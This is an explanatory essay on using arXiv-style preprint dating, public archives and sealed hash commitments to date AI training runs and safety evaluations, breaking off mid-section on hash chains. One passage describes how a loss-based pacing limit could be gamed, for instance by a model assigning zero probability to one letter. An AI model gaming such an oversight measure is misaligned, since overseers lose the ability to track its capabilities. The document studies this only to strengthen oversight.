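# Preprint Priority as a Model for Dating AI Training Runs and Safety Evaluations

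## How arXiv establishes who was first

Preprint priority means deciding who was first with a scientific result by when the authors made their paper public, before a journal reviewed it. In physics and mathematics, that date usually comes from arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a free online repository of more than three million papers. Much of the work of AI companies has no such public date. Outsiders often cannot tell when a company trained a model or tested it for dangerous abilities, or how long the company knew a result before publishing it. Could a record like arXiv's establish those dates too?

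Priority is recognition by a research community that someone was first with a result. A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before peer review, in which a journal has independent experts check the paper. Depositing a document means placing it with an archive or register that its author does not control. A timestamp is evidence that a given file existed no later than a given time. A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers save copies of the weights during the run, and each copy is called a checkpoint. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, including tests for dangerous abilities. Developers report their models' abilities, tests and safeguards in a system card. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models; laws define them by the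 computation they use and sometimes by their revenue.

Besides helping to assign credit, dates on training runs and evaluations could show whether a company knew of a hazard before it released a model, or whether a safety test came before or after the decision it was supposed to inform. These dates could be recorded in a public archive modeled on arXiv, a store of sealed files with public dates, a register of tests that developers announce in advance, an official register required by law, or a system in which outsiders check the records themselves. Each of these would adopt some features of arXiv but not others.

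### From mailed drafts to a public server

Physicists traded unpublished papers for decades before arXiv existed. *Beams of particles and papers* (Delfanti, 2016), a study of how particle physicists publish, describes the older system. After the Second World War, libraries at laboratories and university departments mailed preprints to one another and pinned lists of titles and authors to a bulletin board, where researchers could find papers to request. Rich departments sent out more preprints because postage and copying cost money, and famous departments received more. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, the drawers of preprints filled a hallway. A physicist at a small university might never get to see a paper that everyone at CERN had read.

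Paul Ginsparg, then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote the first version of arXiv over a couple of afternoons in August 1991. In *Preprint Déjà Vu*, a set of questions and answers written mainly for biologists, Ginsparg (2017) recalls a simple email program for one group of physicists. Ginsparg expected it to receive about a hundred papers a year and to be useful for about three months, until the existing distribution system caught up. It was intended partly to make access fairer by giving everyone new papers at the same time, wherever they worked. Proof of priority was a by-product, because a central server that announces each new paper to all its subscribers also creates a shared record of when each paper arrived.

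### From submission to announcement

An author first registers with arXiv, and a newcomer may need an endorsement. The author then uploads the files, adds a title and abstract, and grants arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute the work. According to arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, the date stamp records when the author completes the final step, "Submit Article".

An author who notices a mistake before a paper is announced can withdraw it from the queue with the "Unsubmit" command, change the files and submit again. The paper then takes its timestamp and its place in the queue from the later submission, so nobody can reserve a date with a placeholder and fill in the result the next day. arXiv doesn't create a separate version for changes made at this stage, so a paper's public history starts with the text that readers first saw.

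arXiv then moderates the paper. Ginsparg describes software that detects any overlap of seven words or more with the existing collection, and also checks for missing text and non-scientific content. Volunteer moderators, who are scientists in the relevant field, then usually read only the title and abstract to judge whether the paper belongs in its category and could plausibly interest researchers there. A moderator may get through ten papers in ten minutes. Moderators don't check whether a paper is correct, and some of what they let through proves wrong. When the checks find a problem that needs an administrator, arXiv puts the paper "on hold", one of the stages that authors can follow in *Submission Status*.

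Papers that pass moderation go public at 20:00 US Eastern time, Sunday through Thursday. arXiv assigns the permanent identifier only then, and its first four digits give the year and month. Under the rules in *Availability of submissions*, authors cannot get the identifier in advance and no one can back-date it.

The daily cut-off is 14:00, so a small difference in submission time can greatly change when a paper appears. Suppose two groups submit on Thursday 29 October 2026, one a minute before the cut-off and the other a minute after. Moderators delay neither paper, and no holiday interrupts the schedule.

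| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Date stamp | Thursday 29 October, 13:59 | Thursday 29 October, 14:01 |
| Announcement | Thursday 29 October, 20:00 | Sunday 1 November, 20:00 |
| First digits of identifier | 2610 | 2611 |

The stamps are two minutes apart, the announcements three days. A reader who had only the identifiers would place the papers in different months.

The stamp shows when arXiv received the finished text, and the announcement date shows when anyone else could first have read it. If a third group submits the same result on the Saturday, Paper B still came first, as its stamp shows, but the group cannot have taken the result from the preprint, because nobody outside arXiv had seen it yet. For physicists, the gap between the two dates is normally a few hours or days. If an AI developer finishes an evaluation in March and publishes it in September, the gap is six months,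 and usually only the publication date is public.

### Versions and withdrawals

From the start, authors could update a paper without changing its identifier. Ginsparg explains that new material inherited the paper's original date, so an author could back-date a result without meaning to, and that other papers might still cite passages that had been deleted. arXiv therefore began keeping every version and dating each one separately. The first version has the suffix v1, the second v2, and so on. The identifier without a suffix leads to the latest version, and readers can still open any earlier one.

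An author who no longer trusts a result can withdraw the paper by posting a notice explaining why. The notice becomes the current version, but the earlier text stays readable under its original date. Once arXiv has announced a paper, it considers removing it only if the submitter had no legal right to grant the licence.

Permanence discourages authors from claiming a result too early. Ginsparg writes that serious authors take great care before posting, since a naive error would be embarrassing and impossible to erase; some say they "sweat bullets". The stored versions also let others settle disputes about premature claims. Suppose a mathematician posts a proof with a missing step in May and supplies the step in July, while a rival posts a complete proof in June. Anyone can open the May version and see that the step was missing. Ginsparg makes the same point about claims that shift slightly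 between versions, since readers can compare the texts instead of relying on memory.

A company that revises a system card on its own website and keeps only the new text recreates the problem arXiv had to fix. Readers cannot tell whether a warning in the card was there on the day of release.

### Why physicists honour the date

An arXiv date settles priority because physicists have agreed that it does. Biologists often worry about being "scooped", meaning that someone reads their new preprint, rushes a similar paper into a journal and collects the credit. In his questions and answers, Ginsparg responds that "It can't happen", because the community already accepts the posting as a dated claim that others can cite. The journal paper would come second however quickly it appeared. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints in biology, gives three reasons why arXiv establishes priority in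 physics: the papers carry a time stamp, anyone can read them, and other researchers cite them widely.

Taken literally, Ginsparg's answer is too strong. The norm removes the reward for pilfering from preprints, but it cannot stop a dishonest reader from trying. Ginsparg expects that biologists who took up preprints might go through a period of pilfering before a few public rebukes established the rule.

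Biology is an example of a community without the norm. In 1999, Ginsparg told biologists that their way of assigning credit looked irrational to a physicist, because one laboratory could present a result at a meeting and another could hurry to reproduce it, publish first and get full credit. Everyone at the meeting would know which laboratory had the result first, but the field assigns credit by the date of the journal paper.

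Making papers easy to find supports the norm. Ginsparg argues that once a specialty posts nearly all its papers in one searchable place, nobody can plausibly claim that they "did not see it". The specialties have from several hundred to a few thousand researchers, few enough for a reputation for ignoring other people's work to spread. Sudden competition also brought in experimenters working on magnesium diboride superconductors in 2001 and iron-based ones from 2008, who turned to arXiv to establish priority and kept using it afterwards. Outside bodies have also come to recognise work posted there. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, only on arXiv, and the committees for the Fields Medal in 2006 and the million-dollar Millennium Prize in 2010 both recognised it.

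Ginsparg built arXiv and writes from experience, but he does not count disputes or report how they ended. In 2015 Delfanti interviewed twenty particle physicists in Italy and California, from advanced doctoral students to retired professors. These physicists treat arXiv as the place where they claim credit, which supports Ginsparg's main point, though the sample is small and comes from one branch of physics. One postdoctoral theorist called arXiv "the most important marketplace" and described journal publication as "the dessert". Theorists were more nervous about a paper appearing on arXiv than about submitting it to a journal.

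Most of the physicists interviewed usually just scanned the day's titles and author names, and sometimes an abstract. They downloaded a paper only occasionally, often to read later. So although Ginsparg says that nobody can claim not to have seen a preprint, the most one can assume is that they saw its title. That is enough to establish who came first, but it gives little assurance that anyone has examined the result.

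Peer review happens later, at journals. Ginsparg found that journals had published more than 80 per cent of the high-energy physics papers posted between 2007 and 2014, and that most of the rest were conference papers, theses and lecture notes. Physicists can accept the arXiv date of an unreviewed paper because they separate disclosing a result from validating it, two steps that biologists tend to combine.

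The experimental physicists Delfanti studied used arXiv differently from theorists. They work in collaborations that run particle detectors, and a single paper may list more than a thousand authors in alphabetical order. One postdoctoral researcher had written two articles and "published" 113. An editorial committee decides when and where each paper goes out, so individual members don't control the date or the credit. They post conference papers and technical reports under their own names to make their own contributions visible. A frontier AI developer is more like such a collaboration than a theorist working alone, because many people produce the result and somebody else decides when to make it public. A date on the company's paper would establish the company's claim, but would not by itself show when its engineers first had the finding.

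### Place in the daily list

arXiv announces the papers in each subject roughly in the order in which they arrived. A paper submitted just after the cut-off therefore lands at or near the top of the next list, and for years some authors have aimed for that place. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) measured what it was worth at a time when the cut-off was 16:00, using citations to papers from 2002 to 2004 and downloads of papers from January 2002 to March 2007. In astrophysics, the ten minutes after the cut-off brought in five times as many submissions as any ten-minute period outside the half-hour from 16:00 to 16:30.

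Papers at the top of the list later received far more citations. Readers may notice these papers more, or authors may time their best work to reach the top. Haque and Ginsparg separated the two explanations by looking at papers that reached the top by accident, such as when few people had submitted early that day or when an administrator had moved an earlier paper elsewhere. In astrophysics, they counted a paper as deliberate if it arrived within ten minutes of the cut-off and as accidental if it arrived after the first half-hour, and they left out the papers in between. For the two branches of particle theory, they drew a single line at twenty minutes. Their figures compare the median paper in first place with the median paper lower down.

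| Subject | Citations, all papers in first place | Citations, accidental only | Early downloads, all | Early downloads, accidental only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% higher | 44% higher | 82% higher | 53% higher |
| High-energy physics, theory | 50% higher | 38% higher | 61% higher | 44% higher |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 100% higher | 71% higher | 58% higher | 46% higher |

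The papers that reached first place by accident isolate the effect of visibility. Their authors had not aimed for the top, so the quality of the work is unlikely to explain why these papers were still cited more years after their one day in first place. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra readers lead to a few early citations, which lead to more. The rest of the advantage belongs to authors who deliberately timed their submissions, and they seem to have judged their own work well. Across the whole astrophysics sample, papers submitted in the first ten minutes had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers submitted after the first half-hour.

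Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, found that papers in last place on the list also gained readers and citations compared with those in the middle. In high-energy theory, last-place papers that arrived in the final twenty minutes before the cut-off had a median of 19.5 citations, compared with 8 for papers in the middle. Some of those authors may simply work to deadlines, but Haque and Ginsparg also speculate that theorists in a fast-moving area may have hurried to get a claim out that night and avoid being scooped. The neighbouring field of phenomenology showed no such extra benefit from late submission.

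All these numbers come from three areas of physics between 2002 and early 2007. In the first three of those years, a daily list averaged 13 to 30 papers. Longer lists may have strengthened or weakened the effect. In 2015, Delfanti's interviewees still spoke of getting ready to "push the button at the right moment" for an important paper.

An author who has a finished paper at noon and holds it until just after the cut-off gets a later stamp and a later announcement, but a better place in the list. Such authors evidently value the attention more than a day of priority. If a register of AI evaluations also served as a news feed, developers would have the same reason to wait, and its dates would then show when a developer chose to submit, which might be some time after it had the result.

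### arXiv under strain in 2026

The system described so far depends on people who look at every paper, and in 2026 there were more papers than they could handle. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. AI tools account for much of the increase, because they speed up honest research and also let people produce papers with very little research behind them.

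arXiv tightened its rules in stages. Gault (2026), reporting for the news site 404 Media, traces the sequence. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them. In January 2026 it began to require that new authors obtain an endorsement from an established one; until then an academic email address had been enough. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-written text that they have not checked.

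The ban applies to a narrow class of cases. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold was "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". References to nonexistent papers would count, as would a leftover chatbot remark telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the one-year ban, arXiv accepts an author's new papers only once they have passed peer review, so the author can no longer use arXiv to date their work quickly. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) quotes the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson, who doubts that arXiv's staff can judge every case and every appeal. One study estimated that papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025 contained nearly 150,000 invented references.

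On 1 July arXiv left Cornell University, its home for most of its history, and became an independent nonprofit organisation. Cornell and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, established the new body and appointed its first board. arXiv gave growth as the main reason. It once received about ten papers a month on a computer under Ginsparg's desk, and now employs nearly thirty people. It also expects to raise money more easily on its own. The change matters to anyone who relies on arXiv's dates to establish priority, because the durability and impartiality of the record depend on the institution that keeps it.

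The most direct change to priority came on 1 October, when arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. A limit of three papers in process at a time had existed since 2024, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user who summarised the fine print. Rejected papers count towards the monthly total. Papers submitted by a co-author do not, and the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to submit. Boboris calls the policy a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what a reasonable rate of publication now is.

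Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defended the limit on grounds of fairness. In a statement quoted by Gault, he said that a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time with poor papers, and that good papers could wait "for days or weeks as a result". An author can still keep the original stamp after such a wait, since arXiv's rules allow a paper's identifier to fall in a later month than its submission. But the delay keeps the paper out of view, and until it is announced other researchers can truthfully say that they did not see it.

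Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of science entering the record to how many hours volunteers can spare. Avasthi argues that researchers who use AI agents and automated laboratories can go from a question to a result in days, and that their work is no less scientific for being fast. The objection is reasonable where priority is concerned, because a researcher who works alone and reaches a third result on the 20th of the month must now wait until the 1st to date it on arXiv, while a rival with an unused allowance can post at once. Dietterich would presumably reply that without a limit everyone waits. Both arguments rest on the fact that arXiv can stamp a file automatically but needs a person to decide whether to announce it.

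Submissions have not yet fallen under the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the new rule. One month is too short a test, and the total might have been higher without the limit. But AI developers could overwhelm a register much faster than physicists have overwhelmed arXiv, because a single training run may produce a long series of checkpoints, and software can run evaluations on every one. If volunteers had to glance at each entry, the register would have arXiv's problem from the start.

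### What an AI register would have to copy or replace

Six features make an arXiv date useful, and some are easier to reproduce than others. An outside body holds the record, so the author cannot alter it. Every deposit gets a date that nobody can make earlier. Corrections are added as new versions, and the earlier versions stay unchanged. An AI register could have these three features with existing technology if developers agreed to hand over the files or the law required it.

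Light screening keeps out material that plainly does not belong and leaves it to others to judge whether the rest is true. A register could automate some of this screening or restrict who may deposit, but someone would still have to decide which entries are worth keeping.

arXiv's public visibility is harder to reproduce for AI training runs and safety evaluations. arXiv shows the whole paper to everyone, so nobody can plead ignorance of it. AI developers have commercial reasons to keep training details private, and a full description of a dangerous ability could help people misuse it.

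The sixth feature is a community that gives credit according to the posting date. Physicists compete for recognition from other physicists, who read the same daily list and remember who posted first. AI developers also answer to customers, investors, courts and regulators, and these groups have no shared custom for crediting an early deposit or penalising a missing one.

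## The case for a public archive of training records and evaluation reports

The most direct way to apply arXiv's model to AI would be to build a similar archive. A developer would deposit a short summary of each large training run and a report of each important evaluation. An outside body would date these documents, publish them and keep every version. Different people have argued for parts of this plan, including standard contents for evaluation reports, a shared repository of results, a log of changes to safety policies and a common measure of training progress. Together, these would let readers see what a developer had put on record, and when, without relying on the developer for the date.

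### Safety documents on developers' own sites

Developers usually publish system cards on their own websites. OpenAI, for example, hosts the card for its open-weight gpt-oss models on its own site.

A company can change a web page without changing the date on it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) is still dated 7 August 2025, but OpenAI has evidently since added a line pointing readers to its latest model. That change is harmless, and the page announces a product rather than safety test results, but a company could revise a test result on its own site just as easily. A web archive would show the revision only if it had happened to save the page both before and after the change.

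The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies on a public dashboard called Watchtower. In *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark* (2025), it argued that last-minute changes had weakened Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to its models' abilities. Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0, which dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Anthropic made this change openly, under a new version number, but readers still need both texts, and preferably the company's reasons, to judge it.

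Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty more widely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Some commitments had become weaker between revisions without clear justification. They write that unless companies keep change logs, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a retreat from a commitment. An archive with permanent versions would let outsiders compare the texts, though companies would still have to explain the changes.

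Readers sometimes cannot tell which model a safety report describes. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further tests. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If Google had deposited an evaluation report before the release that named the exact model version, readers would not have had to infer which model Deep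 Think used.

When companies publish precise statements, outsiders can use them quickly. In August 2025 xAI published a policy against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Readers can judge that defence because they know both the threshold and the result.

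### What an evaluation report should contain

An early date on a report is of little use if the report is too vague to check. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, observe that developers often report their tests for dangerous abilities in the style of scientific preprints but leave out basic details of method. After consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, they produced a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could meet it by describing a poor test well.

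Several of the requirements would make a dated deposit much more useful. Developers should name the exact model version they tested and list the safeguards active during the test, because a model that refuses dangerous questions may look less capable than it is. They should state which scores, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what findings would overturn their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. They should also report the number of test items and runs, the uncertainty in the result, a comparison with human performance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether staff disagreed. The summary checklist has no separate entry for the calendar dates of the test, so an archive would have to add one.

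The archive also needs to record which version of a test was used. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a modified version of ProtocolQA, a published set of questions about laboratory procedures. OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who compared o3's score with results from the original would be comparing scores on two different tests.

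*EVALUATION CARDS* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers results scattered across company blogs, papers and leaderboards and attaches them to a description of each test and model. One model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", so the software matches these names to a single stable identifier. Each model's record can include its release date, its size and whether its weights are public. Developers can also state whether a model is still maintained or a newer version has replaced it. The system allows blank fields, since earlier schemes that asked people to fill in long forms by hand attracted few users.

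Many of the fields are in fact blank. Ghosh and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results lacking at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Median completeness of documentation for each benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairings of a model and a benchmark reported by only one party | 98.2% |
| Results reported by several organisations that differed by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

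Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, the developers had given none of the settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders had given 16.6 per cent of them. These figures cover public evaluation results in general, not system cards or safety tests specifically. Still, an archive that accepted whatever developers now publish would probably preserve many incomplete reports.

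Much of the raw material for the system comes from Every Eval Ever, a community repository that stores evaluation results in a common format. It is probably the closest existing counterpart to the evaluation half of a public archive. Contributors can convert results from the main testing programs automatically, so depositing them takes little work. No such collection exists for training records, and until late 2026 the leading companies rarely published even a single measure of how their training runs had gone.

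### OpenAI's record of its training progress

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), released a history of OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the researcher looks up the probability that it gave to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the words or word fragments in the test:

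L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of fragments, and each p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 0.4 would have a loss of about 0.92.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to figures from Pachocki's post listed in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

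Outsiders could learn a lot from this record. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on the same text, taken from its own code, and METR fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

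METR's chart plots OpenAI's models by release date, which may be months after training. Suppose a company releases two models six months apart, with losses of 0.80 and 0.75. Loss then appears to fall by 0.10 a year. If the training runs had ended twelve months apart and the company had held the first model back, the true rate would be 0.05 a year. Deposits made as each run ended would have let METR plot the models by training date.

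These records would also have helped identify the cause of the acceleration. AI may have begun to speed up OpenAI's research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied a backlog of human research and used computing power it had already accumulated. According to the post, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years before it produced a model code-named Spud around March 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw calls this explanation the hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim that it is certain. A dated record of the computation used in each run would be a fair test of part of it, and Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against that figure.

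Mowshowitz (2026) discusses two further doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into fragments, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so the average loss can rise even if the model is no worse. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small. Naming the tokenizer and the test text in a deposit would resolve the first doubt and make the second easier to examine.

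One advantage of compiling a record afterwards is that OpenAI could measure old and new models on the same text, whereas deposits made over four years might have used four different tests. An archive could provide both dated records and comparable results if each deposit included a hash of the finished weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The developer could later run a new test on the old model, and anyone with access to the weights could confirm that it was the same model.

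Anthropic responded to OpenAI's figures within two weeks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed OpenAI's as data that companies rarely share. He objected to Pachocki's further proposal that developers agree not to push the loss below certain limits until they can monitor their models well enough. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and assist users, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that Anthropic also objected to the limit itself, because companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

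Reinforcement learning makes a large difference to capability. Lorica cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers reasoning models with public weights. Among those with the same loss, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, an archive that recorded only pretraining would miss about half the progress, so a run summary should cover later training as well.

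A company could also game the measure by making a capable model score badly, but it has much less reason to do so when it is only recording the figure than when it must stay within a limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that gives every letter Z a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite and lets it pass under any limit. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice a trick that crude but worry about subtler ones. They also think a third party could easily build a shared test text for all the leading companies, which would make their deposits comparable.

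### A one-page deposit

Suppose an imaginary company, Larkfield, trains a model in 2026. It deposits a first version of its record on 1 June, just after pretraining; a second on 10 July, when it finishes testing; and a third on 20 July, when it releases the model.

| Field | Entry | Version | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and run | Larkfield, run 4-A | v1 | Yes |
| Pretraining dates | 2 March to 29 May | v1 | Yes |
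| Earlier weights used | None | v1 | Yes |
| Computation | About 3 × 10²⁶ operations | v1 | Yes, rounded |
| Pretraining loss | 0.79, with the tokenizer and shared test text named | v1 | Yes |
| Final checkpoint | Hash of the weights | v1 | Yes |
| Model design, training data and code | Left out | None | No |
| Later training | Reinforcement learning, 1 to 26 June; hash of the new weights | v2 | Dates and hash only |
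| Model tested | Hash of the June weights; safeguards switched off | v2 | Yes |
| Dates of biology test | 29 June to 10 July | v2 | Yes |
| Score that would rule out concern | Below 40% | v2 | Yes |
| Result | 61% on 200 questions, averaged over five runs; human experts scored 55% | v2 | Yes |
| Questions and prompting methods | Sent to a government institute | v2 | Only the institute's statement |
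| Release | 20 July, ten days after testing ended | v3 | Yes |

Larkfield's model scored too high to rule out concern, and the second version proves that the company had recorded this result ten days before release. So it could not say in September that it had learned of the problem from its customers. If it later found a marking error and lowered the score from 61 to 52 per cent, it would add a fourth version, and the original score would stay readable in the second.

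The archive's records show only when it received each version. Readers must rely on Larkfield's statement that training began on 2 March. They can't tell whether the company chose the 40 per cent threshold before or after it saw the score, because both first appear in the second version. Depositing the threshold separately before the test would show that the company chose it first.

Three short deposits per model are manageable even if every large developer takes part, whereas an entry for every checkpoint would not be.

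### What publication gives away

Companies object that such records help their rivals. Pachocki concedes that the loss figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judges that shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify this. OpenAI even included an internal model in its chart. Larkfield's page leaves out the design, data and code that a rival would need to copy its work, and gives only a rounded figure for the computation.

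That answers most, but not all, of the objection. Competitors can still learn from a good loss figure that some method achieves it, and from the dates how fast a company is moving. OpenAI also chose when to publish, long after most of the models in its chart had come out, whereas Larkfield discloses its loss seven weeks before release. An archive could reduce the disadvantage by asking all the leading developers to deposit the same fields, so that each received the same information about the others that it gave about itself. Kaplan described Anthropic's curve as a response in kind, which suggests such an exchange is possible.

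Evaluations that could enable misuse need more care, because detailed questions and prompting methods from a biological weapons test could help someone get dangerous answers from a model. McCaslin and colleagues therefore advise developers to leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body. Larkfield does this in the second-to-last row of its table. But malicious users may still use a published score to choose which model to try. If even the score is too sensitive to publish, a developer would need a way to establish the result's date while keeping it secret.

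## The case for sealed records that prove a date without publishing

Scientists could date a secret result long before computers. In the summer of 1610, Galileo saw through his telescope that Saturn seemed to have a smaller body on either side. He wanted more time to observe it without letting anyone else claim the discovery, so he sent his correspondents a string of 37 scrambled letters. In November he gave the solution, a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the highest planet to be triple". Robert Hooke announced his law of springs the same way in 1676, as 14 letters in alphabetical order. Two years later he explained that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force".

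The Academy of Sciences in Paris offered a more reliable method. A researcher could deposit a sealed packet, and the Academy would register the date and keep the packet shut. On 1 November 1772 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier deposited a note reporting that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn. The Academy opened it the following May, after he had done more experiments.

In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent the Academy another sealed packet, containing a paper on the mathematics of random motion. He died that June, and the Academy did not open the packet until 2000. The paper contained ideas close to those that Kiyosi Itô published in the 1940s, which became the basis of much of modern probability theory. Some mathematicians now call Itô's formula the Itô–Doeblin formula. The packet established what Doeblin knew in 1940, but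 nobody could use his work for sixty years, and the field grew out of Itô's.

Posting a paper on arXiv both dates a result and publishes it. Anagrams and sealed packets can date a result without publishing it, and an AI developer could do the same with a sealed record, a deposit whose date is public but whose contents stay secret until the depositor opens it. Rivals and attackers would learn almost nothing from the deposit. Sealed records would also avoid arXiv's shortage of moderators, because deposits that nobody can read don't need screening.

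### How to seal a file

The modern version of the packet uses a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that can identify a model's weights. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, and the same file always gives the same string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, so the contents stay secret. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same string either, so the depositor can't swap in another file later.

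Galileo's anagram was weaker in this respect. Johannes Kepler tried to solve it and got a line in rather bad Latin about two companions of Mars. A dishonest astronomer could have waited to see which discovery held up and then announced the matching solution.

Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary company whose model scored 61 per cent on a biology test, decides that even the score is too sensitive to publish. It could seal its report in four steps:

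1. Larkfield finishes the report and saves a copy that nobody will edit.
2. It generates a long random number, the "salt", and adds it to the file.
3. It computes the hash of the whole file and sends only the hash to an outside log, which records the date.
4. When the danger has passed, it publishes the file, salt included. Anyone can run the same hash function on it and compare the result with the string in the log.

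The salt matters because short contents are easy to guess. If the file held only a whole-number percentage, a rival could hash all 101 possible scores in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. A long report has the same weakness if it follows a standard form and only the score is unknown. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, proposes a format for AI records that requires a salt of at least 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Each item in a record gets its own salt and its own hash:

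c = H(n ‖ 0 ‖ s ‖ 0 ‖ v)

Here H is the hash function, n the name of the item, s the salt and v the value. The sign ‖ means "followed by", and the zeros are separators. Including the name stops Larkfield from sealing 61 per cent as the model's score and later presenting it as the human experts' score.

Larkfield must also keep the file. The Academy held Doeblin's paper and could open it long after his death, but a log holds only the hash. If Larkfield deletes the report or loses the salt, the log still proves that something was recorded by that date, but no one can show what was recorded. To prevent this, a register would need a trustee to hold a copy.

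### Who keeps the clock

A hash on its own doesn't show when it was made. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper about a model that turns questions into database queries, the researchers hashed their test plans as they wrote them. But the paper acknowledges that the times come from "our own records rather than an external timestamp", so readers checking the work have to trust the researchers for the dates.

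The simplest outside clock is a service that signs each hash together with the time. Its users must trust it not to sign a false date and not to let anyone steal its signing key. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, then at the telephone research company Bellcore, found a way to remove most of that trust in 1991, in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. They linked the certificates, so that each one contained a hash of the one before. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, uses the same kind of link:

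hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

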